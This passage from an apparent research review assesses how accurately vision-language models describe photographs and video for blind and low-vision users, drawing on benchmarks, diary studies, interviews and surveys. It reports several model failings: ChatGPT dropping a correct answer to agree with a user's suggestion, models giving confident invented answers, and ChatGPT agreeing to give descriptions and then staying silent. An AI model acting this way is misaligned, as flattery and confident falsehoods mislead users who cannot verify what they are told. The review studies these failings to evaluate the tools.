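All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. But the high scores on clean photographs still help explain the errors on damaged ones. GPT-4.1 could evidently recognize nearly all of these products in clean photographs, so unfamiliarity with the products cannot explain most of its errors on the damaged ones.

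Garg and colleagues also fitted a regression for each model, which shows how the problems combine. For an upright photograph, their estimates for GPT-4.1 give

log(p / (1 − p)) = 4.11 − 2.78 × B − 2.50 × F + 2.04 × B × F

where p is the probability of a correct caption, B is 1 if the photograph is blurred and 0 if not, and F does the same for bad framing. A photograph with neither problem has a log-odds of 4.11, which is a probability of 98%. Blur lowers the probability to 79% and bad framing lowers it to 83%. If the two effects simply added up, a photograph with both problems would have a probability of only 24%. The last term raises this to 70%, so a second problem does much less additional harm than the first.

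Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photograph is bad enough, further damage makes little difference. Their choice of photographs may also contribute. They excluded pictures that the crowd workers could not recognise, and those that were both very blurred and badly cropped would often have been among them.

The regressions also show that the models have different weaknesses. Rotation reduced Molmo's odds of a correct caption by 91.5%, more than blur or framing did, but it was the least harmful of the three for GPT-4.1 and Llama. A larger drop in odds does not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. Blur reduced GPT-4.1's odds by 94% and Llama's by 84%, yet GPT-4.1 lost 20 percentage points of accuracy and Llama lost 36. GPT-4.1's accuracy started so close to 100% that a modest number of errors greatly reduced its odds.

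Curved labels, such as those on cans and bottles, had no significant effect overall, although reading tools do poorly on curved surfaces. A model can identify a can of soup from its logo and colours without reading all the words on it, so the result is weak evidence about whether these models could read the instructions on a pill bottle.

Many incorrect captions described a plausible product that was not in the photograph. For a blurred can of kidney beans, Gemini's caption described sliced strawberries, Llama's tomato soup and Molmo's turkey chili. When the edge of the picture cut off the name on a pack of Sprite Zero, three models called it Pepsi and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper. Gemini and Molmo both attributed a rotated box of Select Choice granola bars to Quaker, a much better-known brand, although Gemini's caption also quoted "SELECT CHOICE".

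The granola bars fit the Bayesian account, but the strawberries fit it less well, because nothing suggests that a white can usually contains them. Garg and colleagues did not count how often the wrong answer was a more common product than the right one, so these examples cannot show how many of the errors came from expectations. They also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged guesses.

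The 75% figure does not estimate how often a blind person gets a correct answer, because the test leaves out some photographs. Including those that most people could not recognise would lower the score, and including those with mild problems would probably raise it. The clean and damaged photographs also show different products, unlike the original and edited pictures in CounterCount, so part of the difference in scores may come from the products themselves.

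### Braille, assistive devices and questions without an answer

A team from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University tested a wider range of tasks. In Hildebrandt's (2026) article *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, explains that standard tests mostly used clear pictures taken by sighted people, with short questions and obvious answers. The team therefore asked 106 people with visual impairments what they would use AI for and what had gone wrong, and chose five tasks based on their answers.

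Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) report results for 12 open models in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, while Hildebrandt says there were 13. Each task used only some of the models. Most of the models are from 2024, and the evaluation did not include the commercial ones behind the popular description apps.

The first two tasks used VizWiz photographs. The models' accuracy on users' questions in English ranged from 40% to 76%. The two best models, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, had been trained on VizWiz questions, which partly accounts for their scores. When the researchers translated 500 questions into 34 other languages, PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 76% to 17% and MiniCPM's from 72% to 31%, and both models often replied in English.

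Captions seemed better, with scores of 71 to 81 out of 100. But the scoring method uses CLIP, which Massiceti and colleagues had found less accurate on BLV people's photographs, so the method may miss some of the same things as the captioning models. Karamolegkou and colleagues also read 100 captions that each of the two best models generated for photographs with culturally specific content. About a third were accurate but generic, like a caption that mentions a bird on a coin but not that the coin is a South Korean 500 won piece.

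The braille task used generated images of braille text, with added flaws that are common in BLV people's pictures, rather than photographs taken by blind people. Seven of the eight models scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their transcriptions matched the text, while Qwen2-VL scored 74. Training one of the weak models, Llama 3.2, on braille examples raised its score from about 9 to about 85, so its failure was largely due to a lack of training on braille. Braille may be harder to read in real photographs, where the dots are visible mainly by their shadows.

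To test recognition of assistive devices, the team used 1,036 ORBIT clips. Seven models recognised 52–70% of general objects but only 21–44% of assistive ones. These models are newer than the versions of CLIP that Massiceti and colleagues tested and can give free-text answers, but the gap is at least as large.

The last task tested abstention, which means declining to answer when the image does not contain the answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote 882 questions about 98 ORBIT videos, including some about things the videos did not show. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model replied "Amazon", although the video did not contain enough information to tell. The seven models correctly answered 56–78% of questions on colour, shape and number, and 46–64% of those on position, but only 8–18% of those about absent things. Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only a little,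 or made them decline questions they could have answered.

Those results show a problem that Garg and colleagues' test could not, because every product in that test was identifiable and declining to answer was never correct. In daily use, a blind person may not know that the parcel is out of view, and a model that nearly always answers will nearly always be wrong in such cases.

### Questions about videos

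In a video, the person filming can move between recording something and asking about it. For EgoBlind, Xiao and colleagues collected videos that blind people had filmed and published on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok, and cut them into 1,329 clips (1,392 according to the abstract) averaging 40 seconds. A model could use only the part of the clip before the question, as in real use.

The videos are more authentic than most of the questions. Of the 5,311 questions, about 540 came from the videos and about 300 from blind volunteers. GPT-4o drafted most of the others. Sighted reviewers edited more than 80% of the drafts they kept, and 111 blind volunteers rated a sample of questions on whether someone would really ask them.

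GPT-4o was the best of 16 models, with 59.3% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for three university students. It may have had an advantage because it drafted many of the questions and some of the reference answers. On questions about safety, such as whether it was safe to cross a street, GPT-4o scored 58.8% and the students 91.9%. GPT-4o came closest to the students on questions about using appliances and other tools, scoring 66.4% to their 70.4%. An older Gemini model did slightly better than the students on these questions, perhaps because general knowledge about microwaves and stoves helps even when the controls are hard to see.

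Movement accounts for little of the difficulty in EgoBlind. When GPT-4o received only the frame at the moment of the question, its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points overall and by about 6 points on safety questions. For most questions, EgoBlind mainly tests whether a model can interpret one awkward picture and give a useful reply.

Some answers were true but didn't help a blind person. When asked where the bus stop was, the models correctly placed it on the right side of the road, but the user needed to know that it was directly ahead. To address this, *PAVE* (2026) provides reference answers based on six criteria for blind and low-vision users, including directions relative to the user, safety and brevity.

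Models also tended to answer as if mistaken assumptions in a question were true. One user already standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest one. The models either answered that they did not know or gave directions, including advice to take a boat. About 11% of the reference answers in EgoBlind are "I do not know", because the video is too poor or the answer is not in view. Xiao and colleagues kept these questions to test whether models would decline to answer, but did not report a separate score for them in their main results.

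### Warnings that nobody asked for

A blind person walking towards a step may not know there is anything to ask about. In VIABench, Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether models could give a warning without a prompt, as well as answer questions and guide a person through a task.

The test has 761 videos totalling about 47 hours. Blind and low-vision people filmed 530 of them. There were few public videos of the guidance task, so sighted people staged the other 231, imitating how blind people move and hold a camera. Liu and colleagues used the staged videos only for that task, and acknowledge that the imitations may differ from real behaviour.

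| Model | Unprompted warnings | Questions | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |

Scores are out of 100. Warnings were the weakest task for every model with results on all three, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. For warnings, annotators marked the period in which each of n events needed one, and the score is

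score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

where s is the quality of the warning, from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the model said nothing in time. InternVL3.5-8B responded in time to 43% of events, so its score of 18.5 means that those warnings had an average quality of about 0.43. In the other two tasks the model always knows that it should speak. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini also had to judge each frame separately when giving warnings, without the earlier video that they had when answering questions.

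The models also had trouble writing the warnings themselves. When Liu and colleagues gave nine open models the 32 frames just before each event, so that they only had to write the warning, the best average score was 43.9. LiveCC, a model designed to comment on live video, said something during 76% of the events but scored only 3.1, because it mostly narrated the scene. The scoring formula does not penalize false alarms, which would be a serious nuisance to someone listening for traffic.

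VIABench also tests whether a model detects problems with the camera's view. GPT-5 scored 25.7 for warnings that something was covering part of the lens, and 42.9 for warnings about an unusable view, such as one of the sky. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1 and 63.6. The low scores for a partly covered lens suggest that models often respond as if the picture were complete.

In one example, a person asked how much time was left on a washing machine whose display was too far away to read. GPT-5 responded with a request to move the camera closer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an incorrect answer of 25 minutes. Two open models answered that the panel showed the remaining time, which did not help the person, who could not see it. In another example, a person on a fixed staircase asked why the escalator was not moving. Responses from the same two open models suggested a fault or a loss of service, while those from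 GPT-5 and Gemini explained that the person was on the stairs.

GPT-5 also judged the answers, which may have raised its own scores. Even so, it scored only 2.7 points higher than GPT-4o on warnings and 6.3 points higher on questions, although it is about a year newer. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and none of these image or video tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Unusual capture and rare scenes

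These tests provide much better evidence about unusual capture than artificially damaged pictures do. Each picture in ImageNet-C has only one kind of damage, whereas 59% of Garg and colleagues' damaged photographs had several problems at once. People could identify the product in every one of these photographs, so missing information cannot explain the errors.

None of these tests labels pictures by whether the scene contradicts what people would expect, so their scores cannot show whether models do worse on such scenes. The way the pictures were selected also makes such scenes unlikely to appear. Garg and colleagues kept only single packaged products, ORBIT consists mostly of household objects, and the VizWiz photographs in the CLIP study all match one of 200 common labels. If one everyday photograph in 1,000 showed such a scene, a random set of 1,859 would contain about two. VIABench has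 21 fixed kinds of warning, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no such list can cover the rare events a person may meet outdoors.

Assistive devices are the main exception, because they are rare in web data. But a braille display on a desk is still an ordinary scene, and failing to name it is a different problem from overlooking a dog's fifth leg.

Unusual capture might also do more harm when the content is unusual, because blur weakens the evidence needed to overcome a strong expectation. The closest available result, from Massiceti and colleagues' study of CLIP, gives little support for this. An obstruction lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points for ordinary objects and by about 7 for objects that only blind or low-vision people use. But accuracy on the second group was already 29 points lower, so the 7-point drop was proportionally larger. The test also differed from the case described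 here, because CLIP was choosing from a list of names and none of the pictures contradicted a strong expectation the way a blurred photograph of a three-legged dog would.

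## Studies of blind people using description tools

Researchers have asked blind people to keep diaries of their use of description tools, or have watched them use a tool at home and in unfamiliar buildings. They wanted to find out how often the tools are wrong about the questions blind people ask in an ordinary week, and whether anyone notices the mistakes. Test sets cannot measure either, because they only measure how often a model is wrong about pictures that researchers chose. The studies are small, with between 8 and 20 participants each.

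### Two diary studies

A team at Cornell University ran similar studies before and after description apps adopted VLMs. In the first, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 BLV people used an app that worked like Seeing AI and used a Microsoft captioning model. For two weeks they photographed whatever they wanted described. After each description they recorded what they had wanted to know, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the answer. In the second, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 people a similar app, VisionPal, which used GPT-4o and could also answer follow-up questions. The team collected this data in late 2024, so the results don't cover the much stronger models of 2026.

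| | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Entries analysed | 316 | 551 |
| Mean accuracy of descriptions (out of 3) | 1.96 | 2.91 |
| Descriptions with the top accuracy score | 32% | 92% |
| Descriptions with the lowest accuracy score | 36% | 1% |
| Mean satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Mean trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |

The two accuracy scores measure different things. In the earlier study, researchers compared each description with what a sighted person would perceive in the photograph, and scored it 3 if the two mostly matched, 2 if they partly matched and 1 if they did not match at all. A description could therefore lose points for leaving out the main subject. In the later study, researchers counted hallucinations, and scored a description 3 if it had none, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had two or more. Like CHAIR, which counts invented objects, this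 score did not penalize omissions.

The later study also asked GPT-4o for a single sentence, which limits how much a description can get wrong. Its score of 2.91 measures precision but not recall, so subtracting 1.96 from it would be meaningless. GPT-4o was still clearly better than the old captioning model, since more than a third of the old model's descriptions did not match the photograph at all.

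### Errors in follow-up answers

Participants in the later study asked 626 follow-up questions, across 68% of their entries. The researchers judged that the photograph contained the answer to 549 of these. GPT-4o answered 311 of the 549 (56.6%) correctly and gave incomplete but accurate answers to another 35. It gave false information in 122 answers (22.2%), of which 79 were entirely wrong. It declined to answer 59 questions (10.8%), and the other 22 got no relevant reply, mostly because of technical faults. Of the 468 answers it did give, 26% contained something false.

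Questions about text and graphics were the most common and led to the most errors. GPT-4o gave false information for 54 of these 156 questions and declined 28. It answered 118, so nearly half of its answers contained an error. The mistakes were small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time, address or medicine dose. GPT-4o did much better on visible features such as the colour of a shirt, where 77% of its answers were fully correct.

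Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gap between descriptions and answers comes from training on human ratings, which may reward answers that sound helpful and penalise admissions of uncertainty. Part of the gap probably has a simpler explanation. A model describing a photograph can leave out small print that it cannot read, but people choose which details to ask about, and they mostly ask about things that the description left out. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what the model writes about the same detail with and without a question.

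GPT-4o mostly abstained when a request seemed to involve private information, and rarely because it was uncertain. It was inconsistent about this, transcribing one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refusing to read similar details for another. When text was illegible, it tended to give a confident answer. All 59 abstentions were on questions that the photograph could answer, so each one withheld information that a sighted person could have seen.

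The 22.2% figure also leaves out 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable, some because the photograph was too blurred, was taken too close to the object, or did not show what the person was asking about. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report how many of these questions got a false answer, so the share of false answers among all 626 questions could be anywhere from 19% (if none did) to 32% (if all did). It may be closer to 32%, because the models tested by Karamolegkou and colleagues rarely declined to answer when the answer was out of view.

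### Why trust stayed high

Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated. This is partly because they rated whole entries, so a good description could make up for a wrong answer later in the conversation. More importantly, people can only mark down mistakes they know about. Low ratings usually came after someone had checked the answer. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, GPT-4o said no, but a friend nearby could see it. Another participant was given the wrong seat number on a plane and found out while boarding. Someone given the wrong dose from a medicine label would get no such warning. One participant gradually stopped checking answers because so many earlier ones had been right.

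Diary participants could only report the errors they noticed. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many went unnoticed. Twelve blind people, some with a little remaining vision, used an app called URCam in their own homes to identify 15 packaged products, such as cans of cola and jars of herbs. They went through the set twice. After each label the app gave, they judged whether it was right and how sure they were.

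The errors were real rather than planted by the researchers. Hong and Kacorri trained a classifier on 3,375 photographs that nine other blind people had taken of the same products. They also gave it a simple detector for unfamiliar images. If the top label had a probability below 0.4, or the entropy of the probabilities was above 2.0, the app answered "Don't know" and the person took another photograph. This happened in about 8 of each person's 30 trials. Participants most often responded by turning the product to show the camera another side, which is sensible because the front of a package is much easier to recognise than the back.

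When the app gave a label, it was right about three-quarters of the time. Participants noticed 49% of the wrong labels on average, though this varied a lot from person to person. They noticed errors mainly by touch. One participant easily caught a mix-up between a carton of chicken broth and a can of diced tomatoes because the broth felt more liquid. Touch did not help with cola and diet cola, or with two flavours of sparkling water, because the cans have the same shape and weight. Some participants used what sight they had, and another realised that a label was wrong only when a second, similar can got the same name.

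Participants were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the trials in which they accepted a wrong label, compared with 90% of those in which they accepted a right one. With practice they decided faster, taking 4.2 seconds in the second round instead of 6.8, but they did not get better at noticing errors. They noticed 46% instead of 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. Eight of the twelve participants nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

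The 49% may overstate the share of errors that people notice in ordinary use, because the participants knew they were looking for errors and had heard a list of the possible products. Someone who knows what is in the cupboard may notice more. As a rough illustration, if VisionPal's users had noticed half of its false answers, its 26% error rate would have seemed to them like 13%. They probably noticed a smaller share of the false answers about printed text, which people can't check by touch.

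People also repair wrong descriptions without realising it. In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues studied how BLV people respond to computer-generated captions of pictures on social media, first with six participants and then with another 100. According to Hong and Kacorri's summary, blind users tended to overtrust the captions, even wrong ones that made no sense. When a caption did not fit the post it came with, people often imagined details that would connect the two. They were more likely to conclude that a caption was wrong, rather than incomplete, when its wording stressed the chance of a mistake. The captioning systems of 2017 are now obsolete, but the habit of making sense of a description is not limited to them.

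This habit worked well for one participant in the earlier Cornell study. She photographed a church pew to find out what was on it, and the app described a wooden cabinet with "a white device" on it. She worked out from the colour and location that the device must be a sheet of paper with sermon notes, and gave the description a trust rating of 3 out of 4. Another participant wanted to know whether a chapel was empty before she went in, and concluded that it was because the description did not mention any people. She was right, but her reasoning is safe only if the app always mentions people when they are present. An omission could have left her with a false belief, yet the later study would not have counted it as an error.

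### Live video

With a photo app, the user has to take a picture, wait and ask again. Live video is meant to remove these steps. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) tested it with six blind people and two with low vision in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. The participants used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, for tasks such as comparing spice bottles, finding an umbrella in a room and describing a pick-up point to a taxi driver.

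ChatGPT worked best when the camera was still and the answer was in view. It correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from three held up together. When glare hid another bar's label, ChatGPT advised the participant to tilt the bar and was then able to read the label.

When the answer was not in view, ChatGPT often gave a typical answer instead. When one participant asked about the calories in some cartons of juice, it said that juice usually has about 150 to 170 per serving. The cartons in the study had 35 or 100. Another participant held up two bottles of seasoning and asked for the ingredients, which were printed on a side out of the camera's view. ChatGPT listed what such seasonings usually contain. She asked for the ingredients on the bottles themselves and got much the same list, with a suggestion to check the label. When she asked it to check the label for her, it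 repeated the list and asked whether she could read the label herself. Asking her to turn the bottles round would have been far more useful.

ChatGPT also directed a participant facing a wooden door to a lift behind it. When she asked why, it replied that it had assumed this from typical building layouts. These are some of the clearest cases in actual use of a system relying on expectations when it lacked evidence, and they involved ordinary objects in an ordinary building.

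A user's suggestion could also lead ChatGPT to abandon a correct answer. It correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether they were peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and claimed that this was on the label. This is a serious problem for users who check descriptions by asking follow-up questions, because if they suspect a mistake and name an alternative, ChatGPT may just repeat that alternative.

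The participants also wanted descriptions without having to ask each time. ChatGPT agreed to give them but then stayed silent. One participant turned a bottle all the way round while waiting to hear when its label came into view. Another asked 18 times whether the umbrella was visible before finding it. Directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and in one case ChatGPT reported a staircase behind a participant when there was none. Its encouraging tone made this worse because it told people they were doing well while directing them the wrong way.

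Chang and colleagues chose the tasks, accompanied the participants and stepped in when safety required it. They did not count errors, so the study shows what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often users would encounter them.

### The University of Maryland study of Be My AI

Unlike the Cornell apps, which were built for research, Be My AI is a product that many blind people already use. In October 2026, Mirchandani reported in *AI can describe a picture* on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers instead of the specific information they needed. The study is probably *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same university and tested the same app.

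Eleven blind people first practised ways of steering Be My AI in a laboratory. They could ask for less detail, explain what they were trying to do, or describe the object they were looking for, such as keys on a round green keychain with raised letters. They then used the app in daily life for ten days and discussed the results in an interview. Across 418 interactions, the app's replies were typically more than ten times as long as the participants' typed or dictated messages. Conversations had a median of three turns, but one had 21.

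Most interactions succeeded. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues trace the failures to information missing from the picture, limits of the app, and errors by the model. Many of the longest conversations happened because people had to photograph something several times before the picture was usable, and the app gave little or no help with aiming the camera. It also described where things were relative to the edges of the picture, which is not much use to someone who cannot see it. Participants wanted positions relative to their own bodies.

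Listeners have to hear a long reply in order, so one odd detail is easy to miss among twenty ordinary ones. A false statement is also harder to notice. But this study examined how people control the app, and it has no error rate to compare with the 22.2% in the Cornell study.

### How many of the errors come from unusual images

None of these studies sorted photographs by how unusual they were, so they can't show what share of errors unusual images caused. The earlier Cornell study came closest for photographs that were unusual in how they were taken. Of its 316 photographs, 290 were sharp, but 201 were poorly lit and only 162 showed the whole subject unobstructed. Gonzalez and colleagues compared ratings between users' goals and between places, but not between well-lit and poorly lit photographs. The later study classed questions about many of the worst photographs as unanswerable, which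 excluded them from its error rate. Garg and colleagues' product photographs are still much better evidence that poor capture causes errors.

A few of the reported errors do involve unusual content. One participant in the later study photographed a park sculpture that combined parts of a rabbit, a duck and other animals, and GPT-4o described it as a rabbit jumping. GPT-4o also described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light. In both cases the model replaced a rare thing with a similar but more common one, as the Bayesian account predicts. But the researchers picked out these examples and gave no count of how often the model was right about other rare things.

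More of the errors have everyday causes. Text and graphics account for 54 of the 122 false answers in the later study, and they include common material such as the cooking instructions on a ready meal. The photo may not have captured the print clearly because it was small, curved or badly lit, or the model may be poor at copying numbers exactly. Hong and Kacorri's study used common products and a classifier trained on blind people's own photographs of them. The classifier still made mistakes, and the ones people missed tended to be confusions between packages that feel the same.

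Scenes that contradict expectations would rarely appear in data of this size, as in the test sets of blind people's photographs. About two-thirds of the entries in the later study and 78% of those in the earlier one came from people's own homes or those of friends and family.

### Who took part

All 20 participants in the later Cornell study had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe them as expert users. The 16 in the earlier study all used Seeing AI. Many had learned through practice how far to hold the phone from an object and which answers to doubt. Some took several photographs of the same window or telephone from different distances to see what worked. Beginners lack this experience and would probably take worse photographs, so the apps could make more errors for them. It is harder to guess whether beginners would trust the answers more or less,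 though someone who has never caught the app in a mistake has little reason to doubt it.

Recruitment narrowed the groups further. The researchers found most participants through organisations for blind people, university mailing lists and earlier studies. Both Cornell apps required an iPhone. Sight loss is most common in old age, but the average age was 42 to 46 in every study except Hong and Kacorri's, where it was 54. People who tried a description app, got a bad answer and gave up would be unlikely to volunteer.

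A few heavy users also shaped the results. Three of the 20 participants in the later study asked 174 of the 626 questions, and one of them, an artist, mostly asked about his own clay sculptures. If the 549 answerable questions were independent, the margin of error on the 22.2% would be about 3.5 percentage points. The real margin is wider because the questions came from only 20 people, each with their own habits and home.

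Rare but serious mistakes are the hardest to study this way. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would probably not appear among 549 questions, though a person who asks ten questions a day would encounter it every few months. The Cornell researchers also told participants not to base critical decisions only on the app's answers. This was the right instruction, but it means the diaries provide little evidence about what happens when someone relies on the app and it gets a dose wrong.

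## Surveys, interviews and reported harms

Surveys and interviews can pick up rare mistakes that a two-week diary study misses, because people can report anything they remember from months or years of use. But researchers rarely see the photographs, so they usually cannot check what a tool got wrong or count how often it was right.

### How many people report harm

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults in 2025. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse the answers of the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted people with other disabilities, and 164 had no disability.

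About half of the BLV users (51%) used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. Nearly all the BLV users (93%) used the tools to read text, and about three-quarters used them to find out details such as what was in a can. Sixty-one BLV users (21%) reported that the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%).

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users are harmed more because they cannot check a description by looking, and because some use the tools for riskier tasks such as reading financial or medical information. More frequent use could also explain the difference. BLV users were more than five times as likely as sighted users to use descriptions daily, but only about 2.4 times as likely to report harm. A single description may well be more dangerous for a blind person than for a sighted one, but the survey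 can't show this because it counted people who reported harm rather than harms per description.

"Hurt" could also be read in many ways, so the 21% may include near misses as well as actual losses and injuries. Hanuschock and Silverman give no breakdown. One participant used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader could not read, and it gave "some very incorrect information" that would have led to serious filing mistakes if the participant had not checked with a human. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That participant caught the error in time because the answer, though plausible for many other medicines, was absurd for this one.

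Nevertheless, about 68% of disabled users considered the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. The disabled users may have had more practice or used better tools, or the blind and low-vision people among them may have noticed fewer of the errors.

### When people choose AI over a person

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision (BLV) people in March 2025, before testing models on product photographs. All of them regularly used AI to describe images, and more than 80% had a university degree. Half also used a service such as Be My Eyes or Aira, which connects them to a sighted person, at least weekly to identify products.

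At home, about two-thirds of respondents would rely mostly or entirely on AI to read a food label or identify toiletries or an unknown item. Far fewer would do so to check for allergens (37%) or expiry dates (28%). In a shop, 55% preferred a person's help to find a product, partly because a person may already know where to look.

About 45% of the group would use mostly or only AI to read a medicine label, although several tools warn against it, while 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. These answers may not be contradictory, because the 39 people who gave the first and the 46 who gave the second may all be different people.

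Privacy concerns can favour either AI or a person. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% of respondents leaned towards AI, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss something with a person. When the concern was who might store or share their data, 47% leaned towards a human. Similarly, in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, about 60% of users would rather have AI than a person read sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the images went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users would choose AI.

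Christiane Möller, a blind lawyer at the German Federation of the Blind and Partially Sighted, says in an interview by Koever (2026), *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt*, that she mainly wants a correct answer when she checks food packaging. With a letter from the bank, she also wants to know whether anyone else is reading it. Using an automated system doesn't always prevent other people from seeing the images. Koever cites press reports that some images from Meta's glasses had reached data workers in Kenya.

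### The errors people notice

Garg and colleagues asked respondents how often they encountered five kinds of error, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that lacked critical information had the highest mean, 3.82. Partly correct captions averaged 3.32, and completely made-up ones had the lowest mean, 2.66.

This ranking may reflect which errors people can notice as much as which errors are common. Someone who wants to know the colour of a lipstick notices at once if the caption leaves it out, but may wear the lipstick all day without finding out that the caption gave the wrong colour.

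Some mistakes were too strange to believe, such as green beans described as spark plugs, but others were close to the truth, such as garlic powder described as turmeric or frozen shrimp as frozen chicken. One respondent began to doubt an app's identification of a medicine only because the prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Another, whose husband is allergic to peaches, was told that a can of pears contained peaches. That mistake would only have stopped him from eating the pears, but a can of peaches described as pears could have endangered him.

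For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023. All but one were totally blind or had only some light perception. All 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so many of the reported errors come from systems older than today's VLMs. Several involved page layout. Seeing AI mixed lines of a brownie recipe with the nutrition information beside it, and read out the questions on a form without mentioning the blank spaces for answers. It also gave the date "10/01", which meant 10 January, as 1 October.

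A few participants described errors on things that are probably rare in training data. One had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, and Seeing AI described the crowned woman as an animal. Be My AI called another participant's white cane a hiking pole, and did so again when asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane. Both participants already knew what the picture showed.

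A third participant spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on an imported drink or snack from a Mexican shop, and Seeing AI then failed to recognise the product. A respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind had the same trouble with packages from discount shops such as Aldi. Both failures were probably caused by gaps in a product database, which a better vision model would not fill by itself.

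*Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on evidence from 14 Be My AI users and 50 of the app's descriptions, most of them from social media. Four of the 14 users had encountered invented details. One woman searched for an object that the app had reported behind her, and a sighted person confirmed that nothing was there. Other users found that the app misjudged people's age or gender, for example because a ponytail was out of sight.

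Xie and colleagues also give an example of an omission that would matter to almost any cook. Someone photographed three eggs in a frying pan, and Be My AI described the yolks, the whites and the surroundings. It mentioned a small piece of shell near the broken yolk only when the person asked about shells. The model could evidently detect the shell but left it out of its first description. This is a single example, but it shows that users can miss an unusual detail if they have no reason to ask about it.

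### Checking an answer without sight

People check descriptions against whatever else they know. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants shakes cans to tell beans from corn by the sound. Another could feel that a package was a pack of corn on the cob when an app suggested it was an ice pop or an ice cream bar. A third rejected Be My AI's description of a familiar bar because it listed brands that the bar did not sell. One of Xie and colleagues' participants knew from memory that objects the app described next to her dogs were not there.

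One teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number on a work phone, then checked the answer by calling it, and reached the school counsellor. Other people try a second app, but this does not always resolve the doubt. One participant photographed a room with two apps and still did not know whether an object was a clock or a hat. Two apps can also agree and both be wrong, because they may rely on the same model or make the same mistake on the same bad photograph.

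When Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, the teacher doubted it, having never come across one in a staff room before, but colleagues confirmed that it was there. People judge a description partly by whether it fits their expectations, much as the patterns a model has learned influence what it writes. This helps people catch implausible errors, such as the rattlesnakes and spark plugs, but it fails when a model replaces something unusual with something ordinary, because the false description is then more believable than the true one.

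Of Garg and colleagues' respondents, 48% needed two to four minutes to get the product information they wanted, and another 20% needed five to nine. Most took two or three photographs. Two-thirds of those who answered considered taking a good photograph the hardest part, and only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph had failed. One Be My AI user in Xie and colleagues' study was asked to put the label in the frame but didn't know how. She estimated that using the app to find her way could make a ten-minute task take thirty minutes.

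Checking AI descriptions with a sighted person means giving up some of the privacy and independence that led people to use AI. More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents did so rarely, if ever. Asking a colleague about a vending machine is easy, but few people want to ask about something as private as a pregnancy test.

### What makers tell users

Companies warn users against relying on these systems for many of the tasks where a mistake would be dangerous. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit people from relying on Be My AI to read a prescription dose, check food for allergens or replace a white cane or guide dog. The company also tells users not to cross a street with help from either the AI or a volunteer. It says anyone who ignores these rules should have a human review the AI's answer before acting on it. Users must also give up all legal claims over harm from the AI's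 answers.

Be My Eyes repeats the warning about medicines on its help page, *Using Be My AI*, and adds that people should not use the AI for sensitive personal or financial information. It recommends asking a trusted friend or relative instead. The terms rule out any use of the service, including calls to volunteers, that could affect health or safety, so a blind person alone with a medicine bottle has no approved way to read the label through the app.

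Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) describes the app as a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class under EU rules. It warns that Seeing AI "is not always accurate" and that nobody should use it where they could be harmed, or as their main source of information about their surroundings. It makes users responsible for assessing the conditions and the risk, which is difficult for someone who cannot see whether the light is poor or the label is in the frame. The manual describes the app as safe and effective when used as intended, but the intended use excludes dangerous situations.

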